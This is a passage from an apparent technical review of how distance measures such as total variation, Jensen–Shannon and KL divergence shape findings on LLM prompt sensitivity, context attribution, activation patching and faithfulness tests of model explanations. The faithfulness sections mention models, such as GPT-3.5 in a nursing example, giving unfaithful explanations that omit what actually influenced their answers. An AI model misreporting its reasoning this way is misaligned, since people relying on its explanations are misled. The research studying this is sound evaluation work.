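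Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a sensitivity score that doesn't need the right answers. They average the model's answer distributions over 30 rephrasings, take the entropy of the average, and divide by the logarithm of the number of classes $C$. JS can be extended to many distributions as the entropy of their average minus their average entropy, so the score splits into two parts:

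$$S = \frac{1}{\ln C}\Big[\mathrm{JS}(p_1,\dots,p_{30}) + \frac{1}{30}\sum_i H(p_i)\Big]$$

The second part is uncertainty that would remain if the wording had no effect. On a two-answer question, a model that gave each answer a probability of 50% under every wording would get the maximum score. Errica and colleagues avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes each $H(p_i)$ close to zero. The score then reflects only how often each answer is the most probable, so in practice it measures flips. Its size also depends on the number of classes. If 27 rephrasings give one answer and three give another, the score is 0.47 with two classes and 0.18 with six.

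Their second score, called consistency, is one minus TV, but it compares two inputs of the same class rather than two prompts. When Llama 3 70B sorted texts from the Web of Science database into seven classes, its sensitivity was 0.04 and its consistency 0.48. Rephrasing the task rarely changed its answers, but two texts of the same class typically got answer distributions that overlapped by less than half. On TREC, a set of questions to classify by topic, both scores were higher, with sensitivity at 0.13 and consistency at 0.69. A reader who took consistency as a measure of robustness to wording would wrongly conclude that the model was more robust on TREC.

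### Scores that compare probabilities

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the mean JS between a model's answer distributions under two conditions that differ in persona or context rather than wording. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) defines a score called $R_{stab}$, based mainly on the JS between output distributions at each step of generation when the input changes slightly. Dividing JS by its maximum, ln 2, gives a scale from 0 to 1. Maloyan also defines a score for decisions, the expected probability that a small change leaves the decision the same. This equals one minus a flip rate.

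Computing JS over open-ended answers requires either top-token probabilities or repeated sampling. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) avoids both by measuring how far the log-probability of one reference answer drops. It uses flips and JS as secondary checks.

Liu and Chu derive an approximate upper limit on such changes. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the model's hidden states for two prompts at some layer, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability of answer $y$. For a small change in the hidden state, the change in log-probability is roughly the gradient times the change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is no larger than the product of their lengths:

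$$\big|\ln \pi(y\mid h_1) - \ln \pi(y\mid h_0)\big| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \ln \pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

The answer's probability can therefore change a lot between two prompts only if it depends strongly on the hidden state and the prompts' hidden states are far apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the limit on the change in probability grew with it.

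The approximation is reliable only when the hidden states are close, and a distance of 70 does not show that they are. The limit can also be far above the actual change. Liu and Chu found a higher limit for digits than for option letters, although the log-probabilities of digits changed much less. When they copied one prompt's hidden state into the other's computation three-quarters of the way through Qwen1.5-4B, the mean difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 0.73. Some reduction was expected, because the later layers then start from a shared state.

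Within each series, models with a higher average limit also had a higher PromptSensiScore. But the study has 11 models in four series, so each trend is based on two or three models. The relationship may also be loose. On a two-answer question, a right answer at 95% has to lose 0.64 nats of log-probability before it flips, while one at 51% has to lose 0.02, so the same change in log-probability could raise one model's PromptSensiScore and leave another's at zero.

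### A score based on interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for changes that the final output may not show. They mask different combinations of words in a question and its options to split the log-odds of the right answer into contributions from sets of words. In their example, a model must say which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template becomes "ANSWERS", the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together falls from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switches to a wrong answer.

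Their score averages the relative change in the larger contributions, dividing each difference by the mean of the two absolute values. Any contribution that changes sign scores the maximum of 2. Across 50 open models, the score ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score corresponds to a contribution growing about 4.5-fold, although the templates differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

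Models with higher scores had lower output consistency. But most of the large contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, which Qin and colleagues interpret as instability that output measures don't detect. The contributions add up to the log-odds, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel and leave the output distribution unchanged. The score may help explain why a model is sensitive, but a high score doesn't establish that the model's behavior changed.

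### Three models and two rankings

Suppose three models answer two-option questions, and we reword every prompt once. For models X and Y, rewording changes the output distribution on only a tenth of the prompts, where the probability of the original top answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 for X and from 0.95 to 0.05 for Y. For model Z, that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 on every prompt.

| Model | Flip rate | Mean TV | Mean JS | Mean fall in log-probability |
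|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |
| Y | 10% | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.29 |
| Z | 0% | 0.40 | 0.119 | 0.55 |

X and Y are equally fragile by flip rate, and Z is perfectly robust. By mean TV, however, Z is the most sensitive and X hardly reacts. JS and log-probability give the same order as TV. Output consistency, PromptSensiScore, and Errica and colleagues' sensitivity at temperature zero give the same order as the flip rate.

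The flip rate gives the right ranking for a greedy deployment. If the original top answer is always correct, rewording lowers greedy accuracy by 10 points for X and Y and leaves Z's unchanged. Mean TV suits a deployment that samples at a temperature of 1, where accuracy falls by 0.2 points for X, 9 for Y and 40 for Z. Even under greedy decoding, rewording brings Z closer to flipping by reducing its margin from 0.90 to 0.10.

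### Sensitivity as a scoring artifact

All these scores assume that the researcher has read the model's answer correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from misreading answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method picks the most probable option for multiple-choice questions and extracts the answer by fixed rules for most open-ended tasks. The alternative uses a second language model to judge whether the response matches the correct answer.

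On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates was as follows:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
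|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge made little difference on MATH, where the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with either method. The conventional scorer for MATH recognizes equivalent expressions, so a well-built set of rules can work as well as a judge.

These results fit the earlier finding that first-token probabilities often disagree with written answers. A template that ends in "Answer:" prompts the model to give a label, while one that ends after the last option may prompt it to write a sentence. Liu and Chu used 12 templates in their main experiments, only four of which end in "Answer:". They found that in most models the template explained more of the variation in next-token logits than the question did. Part of that effect probably reflects whether the model gives its answer in the next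 token, rather than which answer it prefers.

But Hua and colleagues' human check doesn't support the conclusion that wording hardly matters. Annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. This is a strict standard, since a 2.6% chance of a different result on each template, independent of the others, would be enough to lower the figure to 73%. Even so, the standard deviation of accuracy misses changes between right and wrong answers when gains and losses cancel, as they did in compressed models.

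Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with deterministic decoding and 13 models. Paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by no more than five points, but up to 48% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B's answers to the original questions were as accurate as its majority answers across paraphrases, but the original and majority results differed for 23% of the questions.

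Some of these conflicts depend on which labels are used. Faghih and colleagues labeled answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B was correct about 1% of the time, yet 47% of its paraphrase sets had conflicting labels. Most of those conflicts must be between incorrect and not attempted, so grading answers only as right or wrong would have made the model look stable.

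Dropping non-answers can hide sensitivity too. *PSF-Med* excludes the 3.2% to 8.7% of responses that it can't read as yes or no, including refusals, so a paraphrase that turns an answer into a refusal may not count as a flip. On personality and attitude questionnaires, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the non-answer rate separately from the change in score, which it divides by the range of the scale. The nine models tested gave no valid answer to 13% of items.

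Using a judge also adds another prompt whose wording can matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judge prompts on six features, including length and how they described the judge's role. Grouping the prompts by any of these features explained the agreement between judge models no better than grouping them at random, so there is no obvious rule for writing a reliable judge prompt. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced their Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini, but that comparison doesn't test the wording of the judge's instructions.

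### Do different measures rank models differently?

Measures that count changed answers tend to agree. *PSF-Med* found this for its two ways of counting flips. In Faghih and colleagues' results for TruthfulQA, ranking the 13 models by how often the original result differs from the majority gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of paraphrase sets with conflicting labels (rank correlation 0.89). However, Llama 3.1 8B is the fourth most sensitive model by the first measure and the eighth by the second.

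A study that reports only how much accuracy varies can rank models in an order unrelated to how often their answers change. In the same data, the rank correlation between the size of a model's accuracy change and how often its original result differs from the majority is −0.01. Qwen3 1.7B is the most sensitive of the 13 models by disagreement with the majority and ties for the least sensitive by accuracy change.

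Larger models tend to be less sensitive, and this finding has held up under quite different measures. Faghih and colleagues found it in the Qwen3 series when measuring changed results, and Qin and colleagues found it within several series using their interaction score. In *Compared to What?*, the larger of two Qwen3 models also reacted slightly less to a gender swap, measured by the change in log-odds.

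### Does counting flips exaggerate fragility?

Model X is the strongest evidence that the choice of distance affects findings about robustness to prompt wording, because a shift of two percentage points in its probabilities gave it the same flip rate as Y. With greedy decoding, a flip is a real change for users however little the probabilities moved, since they see only the answer. But if answers are sampled, X's users would hardly notice the change.

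Comparing the flip rate with mean TV helps distinguish these cases. Felicio found the two nearly equal for compressed models. The ratio of flip rate to mean TV is 1.1 for Y but 50 for X, which shows that X's flips came from near-ties. A researcher could also report the original margins of the questions that flipped.

Pooling many wordings can also exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results in 15% of its paraphrase sets on GSM8K, but its result on the original wording differed from the majority on only 3% of questions. The risk for someone who asks a question once is closer to the lower figure.

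Counting flips can also understate sensitivity. *Compared to What?* gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer. In the paper's simulations, JS detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

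Even with a better distance, a study needs to compare its results with the effect of harmless rewording. When *Compared to What?* swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. In a separate test on medical triage with two Llama models, gender changes had no significant effect beyond that of paraphrases on any of five measures: flips, KL, JS and two measures of agreement between answers.

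## How does the choice affect which inputs get credit for an output?

Attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt a response depended on. The usual method is to delete one sentence from a document in the prompt, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this for each sentence. The sentence whose removal changes the output most gets the most credit. The model has already written its response, so researchers usually use teacher forcing, which means scoring that same response under each shortened prompt.

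### Support and opposition

*ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses only the probability of the original response. It deletes many random sets of sentences, converts the response's probability after each deletion to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remained. Each sentence's weight in that model is its score. *ContextCite* fits the model with LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero, because a handful of sentences can often explain a statement.

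A long response has a tiny probability, so its log-odds almost equal its log-probability. A sentence's weight is then roughly the average drop in the response's log-probability when that sentence is missing. The two scales differ for short, confident answers, where a fall in probability from 99.9% to 99% lowers the log-odds by 2.3 but the log-probability by only 0.009.

Unlike a distance between output distributions, both versions have a sign. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the answer "two" and 20% to "four". One sentence in the document supports "two" and another contradicts that answer.

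| Sentence removed | New probability of "two" | Drop in log-probability of "two" | TV | JS | KL, original prompt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 50% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.051 | 0.19 |
| Contradicting | 99% | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.058 | 0.43 |

JS and KL rank the contradicting sentence first, although that sentence made the answer less likely. TV ranks the supporting sentence first, but its two values don't show that the sentences pushed in opposite directions.

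KL with the original prompt first is the average of the signed score over all the responses the model could have given. When we remove the contradicting sentence, the log-probability of "two" rises by 0.21 and that of "four" falls by 3.00. The average drop, weighted by their original probabilities of 80% and 20%, is 0.43. It is positive because the contradicting sentence strongly supported "four", which the model happened not to answer.

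A researcher who wants to know why the model produced "two" needs the signed change in the log-probability of "two". An unsigned distance measures more broadly whether a sentence in the input affected the model's output distribution. It will also detect a sentence that only moves probability from "four" to "six", which the log-probability of "two" would miss. The researcher can report both the distance and the sign of the log-probability change without running the model again.

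### Ranking sentences by Jensen-Shannon divergence

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and adds up JS over the tokens of the response:

$$\mathrm{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_j,\ p_j^{(-i)}\big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the next-token distribution at position $j$ of the response with the full document, and $p_j^{(-i)}$ is the distribution at the same position when sentence $c_i$ is removed. The tests used three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, with Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked sentence was the gold sentence, meaning the one identified as the evidence for the answer. The accuracies below are averages over the four models.

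| Dataset | Questions | Sentences per document set | ContextCite | ARC-JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| Hotpot QA | 1,000 | 51.1 | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | 56.9% | 70.2% |

ARC-JSD was more accurate in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 4.9 to 17.3 points and averaged 10.6 points, though Li and colleagues report the average as about 10.7%.

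The two methods also differ in what they delete, so these results don't show that JS is a better measure than log-probability. ContextCite estimates its weights from 256 runs with random deletions, which makes them noisy when the context has 94 sentences. Noise should matter much less with five sentences, because there are only 32 possible sets to delete. Consistent with this, the gain on TyDi QA was less than half as large as on the other two datasets.

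When a document repeats information, random deletion can give credit to sentences that get none when they are removed one at a time. Suppose the answer has a probability of 90% if either of two sentences is present and 10% if both are missing. Removing only one of them doesn't change the output distribution, so both score zero under any distance. If each sentence is instead randomly deleted in half of the runs, a linear model fitted to the log-odds gives each a weight of 2.2.

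ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence plus one for the full document, which comes to about 95 runs on MuSiQue. It was up to three times faster than ContextCite, but would lose this advantage on documents with more than 255 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), a follow-up to ContextCite, notes that LASSO can work with fewer deletions than there are sentences.

A fairer test keeps the deletions the same and changes only the distance. Li and colleagues compared JS with KL, TV, Wasserstein distance and MMD in this way, on the same datasets and models, and found that JS gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. They present the results as plots rather than numbers. KL and TV take about as much computation as JS, so any advantage over them has to come from accuracy. Wasserstein distance and MMD take much more, so the comparison with them reflects both accuracy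 and computation. Small gaps in accuracy would be weak evidence, since an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points.

JS might do better than TV here because it grows with the square of small shifts, so many small shifts add little to the total. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the probability of a single decisive token from 95% to 5%, while removing another raises the probability of each of 20 tokens from 50% to 55%. Summed TV is 0.90 for the first removal and 1.00 for the second, while summed JS is 0.49 and 0.025. If the facts in a response depend on a few tokens, the sentence that supplied them will get more credit under JS. Two examples from Li and colleagues fit this. In the response "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed most to the score, and in a response about a shipbuilding company, most of the score came from pieces of the founders'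 names.

### Long responses

All sentences in a document are scored on the same response, so dividing the scores by the response's token count would not change their order. But a longer response contains more text that can add to a sentence's score. In one of Li and colleagues' medical examples, the question is why patients should not take ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, during pregnancy. The sentence that answers it, about harm to the fetus, scored 20.3. A sentence on two other side effects scored 16.7, and one stating what the drugs are for scored 9.8. The response repeated all three. The ranking is reasonable as a record of where the response's words came from, but someone checking the medical claim would do better to score only the words that answer the question.

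The upper limit on JS makes this worse in long responses. A sentence that completely changes the one token containing the answer can get at most 0.69 nats of credit, while a sentence that shifts 100 other tokens by 0.01 nats each gets 1.0. Log-probability has no such limit, so a token that falls from 95% to 0.1% counts for 6.9 nats. The limit on JS does, however, prevent one improbable token from dominating the score.

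The length of a response also affects which threshold is suitable. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they estimate is close to the median noise. But noise adds up over tokens, so a 200-token response would have about 20 times as much as a 10-token one. A threshold per token would be safer.

At least one published score can't be a plain sum of per-token JS divergences. For the response "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", the top sentence scores 41.86. JS divergence is at most one bit per token, so the sum would need at least 42 tokens, far more than this response has. The score must use a different scale or cover more text than the example shows, and readers shouldn't compare such scores between questions.

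### Agreement with gold sentences

Li and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sentences that support a response, from contributive attribution, which finds sentences that caused it. They describe their method as contributive, but gold labels record which sentences support the answer.

The difference matters when the model can produce the answer from its training alone. Removing the gold sentence may then change almost nothing, and the correct causal conclusion is that no sentence mattered. Top-1 accuracy still counts a success if the gold sentence has the largest of several negligible scores. A model may also take its answer from a sentence outside the gold set, and the benchmark then penalizes any method that correctly identifies that sentence.

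So agreement with gold sentences shows that a ranking is useful for finding citations. If deleting a sentence changes the output distribution, that is causal evidence that the sentence had an effect, whether or not an annotator would have chosen it. The accuracy figures therefore can't show which distance measures that effect best.

A test of which distance best identifies the sentences that cause an answer shouldn't favor any distance in advance. A ranking by JS will tend to look good if the test measures how much JS changes when the top-ranked sentence is deleted, and the same is true of log-probability. One alternative is to delete each method's top-ranked sentence, let the model write a new response, and count how often the answer changes, which tests whether the sentence was necessary. Another is to keep only the top few sentences and count how often the answer stays the same, which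 tests whether they were sufficient.

### Removing a step of reasoning

Models that reason before answering write much of their own input, so researchers can also ask which sentences in that reasoning deserve credit for the final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used ten hard math problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per solution, and measured each sentence's importance in two main ways.

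The forced-answer method stops the model at a sentence, adds a phrase introducing the final answer, and samples 100 answers. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and after it. Sentences that carried out calculations scored highest.

The other method lets the model keep reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. The new sentence often meant nearly the same thing, so they used only rollouts in which its embedding similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median. They again measured importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers. This time, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps scored highest. Results were similar for a smaller model based on Llama on the same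 problems.

A calculation changes the answer the model would give if forced to stop and answer there. But if an earlier plan called for that calculation, the model will usually redo it after the researcher removes it. Removing the plan can lead the model to take a different approach. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy in the rollouts rose sharply at that sentence. The forced answers did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

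Both methods used KL, so the intervention alone changed which kind of sentence ranked first. Bogdan and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with TV or JS, so we can't tell whether changing the distance would have mattered as much.

Zero counts are again a problem for KL when the distributions are estimated from sampled answers. Suppose 100 rollouts that keep a sentence give the right answer 90 times and the same wrong answer 10 times. Of 50 rollouts without the sentence, 30 give the right answer, 19 give that wrong answer, and one gives a new answer. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first, so the new answer makes KL infinite if it is computed directly from these counts.

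| Treatment of the unseen answer | KL |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.29 nats |
| Add 1 to every count | 0.29 nats |
| Add 0.01 to every count | 0.37 nats |
| Add one billionth to every probability | 0.60 nats |

One stray answer in 50 can therefore double a sentence's importance. TV is 0.30 with the stray answer and 0.29 without it.

Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become less reliable when few rollouts (fewer than 10, for example) contain a different sentence. Small samples also tend to inflate KL estimates, even for a sentence with no effect. This bias should mostly raise the scores of calculations, because the model often repeats them, leaving few rollouts with a different sentence. It's therefore unlikely to explain why plans scored higher.

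Like any unsigned distance, these scores don't show whether a sentence helped. Bogdan and colleagues measured effects on later sentences with a signed score, the change in the probability that a similar sentence appears. In a problem about counting the digits 4 and 8 in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

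They also blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured the KL at those tokens. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the rollout results, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention aims to isolate direct effects, while rollouts also include effects that pass through other sentences.

### Credit inside the model

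Researchers use similar methods to find which parts of a model carry a prompt's effect to the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. A study by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, first released in 2023, examined how the choice of metric and method affects the results. Three common metrics are the change in the answer's probability, KL, and the logit difference, which is the answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative answer.

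Suppose there are only two possible answers and patching a component raises the logit difference by 1.

| Probability of the answer | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | KL, unpatched run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2.7% | 1 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| 99% to 99.6% | 1 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The logit difference gives a component the same credit however likely the answer was to begin with. Probability and KL give it far more credit when the model was undecided. This suits a researcher who cares about visible behavior, but it can hide a component that makes an already unlikely answer even less likely. KL also can't distinguish that component from one that makes the answer more likely. The logit difference, however, requires the researcher to choose the answer and its rival in advance, and it ignores changes to every other token.

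In an open-ended task, there may be no obvious pair to name. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age affect film recommendations. They compared conversations with and without such hints in five models. At each layer, they copied the internal state at the last token of the prompt from the conversation with hints into the neutral one, and measured how much of the difference in next-token predictions this recovered:

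$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{hints}})}{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{hints}})}$$

They added a small constant to the denominator and limited the result to between 0 and 1. The lower limit changes negative scores to zero, so a layer that moves the output away from the target gets the same score as a layer that does nothing.

Yan and colleagues chose JS over KL because the first token of a film title may be likely in one conversation and have almost no probability in the other. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for more than 90% of the JS. Most of these tokens began titles associated with the user's implied identity, so the distance was measuring a change in content, at least where the hints had a strong effect.

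Replacing JS with TV or the sum of KL in both directions left seven to nine of the top ten layers the same. In a model with 32 layers, two random sets of ten would share about three. The agreement makes sense because every layer is scored on how far it moves the same starting distribution toward the same target. But the comparison only covers which layers are in the top ten, and the experiments that removed the effect of a hint used just the top two layers for each attribute.

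The size of the score still depends on the distance. If patching a layer moves the output halfway to the target and the overall change is small, the layer recovers 50% of the difference by TV but about 75% by JS, because halving the remaining shift cuts JS to about a quarter. Anyone reporting a layer's share of an effect should therefore say which distance they used.

Li and colleagues also used JS to rank components, but they needed a signed measure to decide which ones to weaken. Among the five top-ranked components of Qwen2-7B, they weakened those that moved its output away from the words of the response. On 200 Hotpot QA questions, this lowered the share of answers that contradicted the evidence in the document from 13.4% to 8.2%, or by about ten answers. Weakening random components lowered it only to 12.7%.

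### Controls matched by their effect

Almost any disturbance inside a model changes its output somewhat, so a large change after an intervention doesn't show that the model responded to anything specific. Researchers therefore compare the intervention with a random one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that the usual control, adding a random vector of the same length as the tested vector, is too weak. A random vector typically disturbs the output less, which makes the tested vector look more distinctive than it is.

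Ferrara instead adjusts the random vector until the mean JS between the resulting and undisturbed next-token distributions matches that of the real intervention. The match was close for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.231 for the control and 0.234 for the intervention. For Mistral 7B, the control's mean JS was about 40% too high, at 0.080 against 0.057. The other six models had only controls matched on length.

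The study tested whether models can report that someone has altered their internal computation, and they could not. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from the two models with adjusted controls, the altered run ranked higher on the models' reports 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The matched control would have mattered more if the models had succeeded, because it could have shown whether they recognized the particular change or only a general disturbance.

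Two interventions with the same JS can differ on other measures. For a single prediction with a JS of 0.23 nats, TV can range from about 0.33 to 0.65, so the control and the real intervention might change quite different numbers of answers. A study whose outcome depends on changed answers could match the two interventions on flip rate instead, or report the flip rate for both.

Matching a control on its effect is useful only when the outcome being studied is something other than the matched distance. Ferrara, for example, matched on JS and then looked at what the models reported. A researcher who ranks sentences by JS can't use a JS-matched control, because the matching would remove the difference the ranking is meant to find. Deleting unrelated sentences of similar length is a better control, since it shows how much the output changes when any text of that length is removed.

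## How does the choice affect tests of whether explanations are faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it names what influenced the answer. GPT-3.5's explanations in the nursing example were unfaithful because they never mentioned gender. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change part of the prompt, measure how much the output changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that part.

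The distance determines which input changes count as influential. Faithfulness tests also differ in how they compare a change's influence with whether the explanation mentions it, and it's easy to confuse the effects of these two choices.

### Inserting a word

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed the Counterfactual Test in 2023. In this test, a researcher inserts a word into a question and runs the model again. If the model's label changes, the word mattered, and the model's new explanation should mention it. The unfaithfulness score is the share of such words that the explanations leave out.

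Siegel and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The text described a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis was that the horses were scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" a probability of 75%. After "joyous" was added before "horses", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 94% and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The model passed the test because the label changed and the explanation mentioned the added word.

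The test has a loophole, because a model that repeats the whole question as its explanation never omits an influential word and scores 0% unfaithful. It also relies on label flips, so it counts a shift from 49% to 51% and ignores one from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which is the correlation between the TV that an insertion causes and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If $m$ is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention, the score is

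$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{TV})}\,\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

A model that mentions words regardless of their influence scores about zero.

They tested three sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The models saw 20 solved examples with explanations written by people and imitated them. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it explained its answer after giving it:

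| Dataset | Task | Unfaithful by the Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful of the three by the Counterfactual Test and the least faithful by the CCT. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

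### Did the distance cause the reversal?

The CCT replaced label flips with TV, but it also began to penalize mentions of words that had no effect. Either change could have caused the reversal. Siegel and colleagues also ran the CCT with JS instead of TV, and e-SNLI still scored highest, above ECQA and ComVE, so the result is unlikely to be specific to TV. But JS and TV both measure the size of a shift, so this check doesn't show whether the CCT would have given the same result with label flips.

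In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models from eight families on the same three datasets, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. They added phi-CCT, a version of the CCT that correlates mentions with label flips instead of with TV, so it needs no token probabilities. Across their combinations of model, dataset and prompt, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 6% for the original Counterfactual Test.

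Like the Counterfactual Test, phi-CCT uses label flips, and it differs from that test only by penalizing mentions of words that changed nothing. The CCT applies the same penalty and differs from phi-CCT only in the distance it uses. Adding the penalty changed the scores a lot, while changing the distance changed them little, so the penalty probably caused the reversal in the Llama 2 results. This is an inference, because the 92% figure comes from other models and covers many settings at once.

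The algebra shows how strong the penalty can be. Let $r$ be the share of insertions that flip the label, $h$ the rate at which explanations mention those words, and $f$ the rate at which they mention the others. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = (h-f)\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m(1-m)}}$$

The Counterfactual Test and phi-CCT both use only the label flip, $h$, but they can rank models differently. Suppose one word in ten flips the label. A verbose model mentions 76% of the words that flip it and 70% of those that don't, while a terse model mentions 71% and 20%. The verbose model does better on the Counterfactual Test, but its phi-CCT is only 0.04, compared with 0.35 for the terse model.

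The 2025 results also suggest that the verbosity came from the human explanations that models imitated. People wrote longer explanations for ECQA than instruction-tuned models wrote unprompted, and shorter ones for the other two datasets. Models that imitated the human explanations mentioned more words of both kinds on ECQA and fewer on the other two.

### The share of insertions that do nothing

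TV and label flips can only give such similar results if they mostly agree about which words mattered. The 2024 paper lists randomly selected insertions with their effects. Nine of them, from e-SNLI with Llama 2 70B, are as follows:

| Inserted word | TV | Label flip | Mentioned in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| joyous | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| gloriously | 0.21 | no | yes |
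| corrupt | 0.07 | no | no |
| prominent | 0.02 | no | no |
| shaky | 0.02 | no | no |
| badly | 0.02 | no | yes |
| deliriously | 0.01 | no | no |
| wholesome | 0.00 | no | no |

Five of the nine words moved the probabilities by two points or less, and the two that moved them most also flipped the label. Across the nine words, the correlation between TV and flips is 0.97, and the correlation with mentions is 0.67 for TV and 0.60 for flips. Nine cases are weak evidence on their own, but Siegel and colleagues also found that most insertions had small effects across the 62 models. When models explained before answering, their answers were more confident and intermediate effects were even rarer.

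The 92% depends partly on the insertions. A random adjective usually has no effect and occasionally changes the meaning of the sentence, so almost any distance will separate the two kinds of insertion. Perturbations with moderate effects could give a different result. Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions lower the top answer's probability from 95% to 65%, 5 change which of two nearly tied answers is on top by shifting two percentage points, and 75 have no effect. If the explanations mention exactly the first 20, the correlation with TV is almost 1, while the correlation with flips is −0.11. A researcher who plans to use phi-CCT should first look at a histogram of the effects, if the probabilities are available for at least some models.

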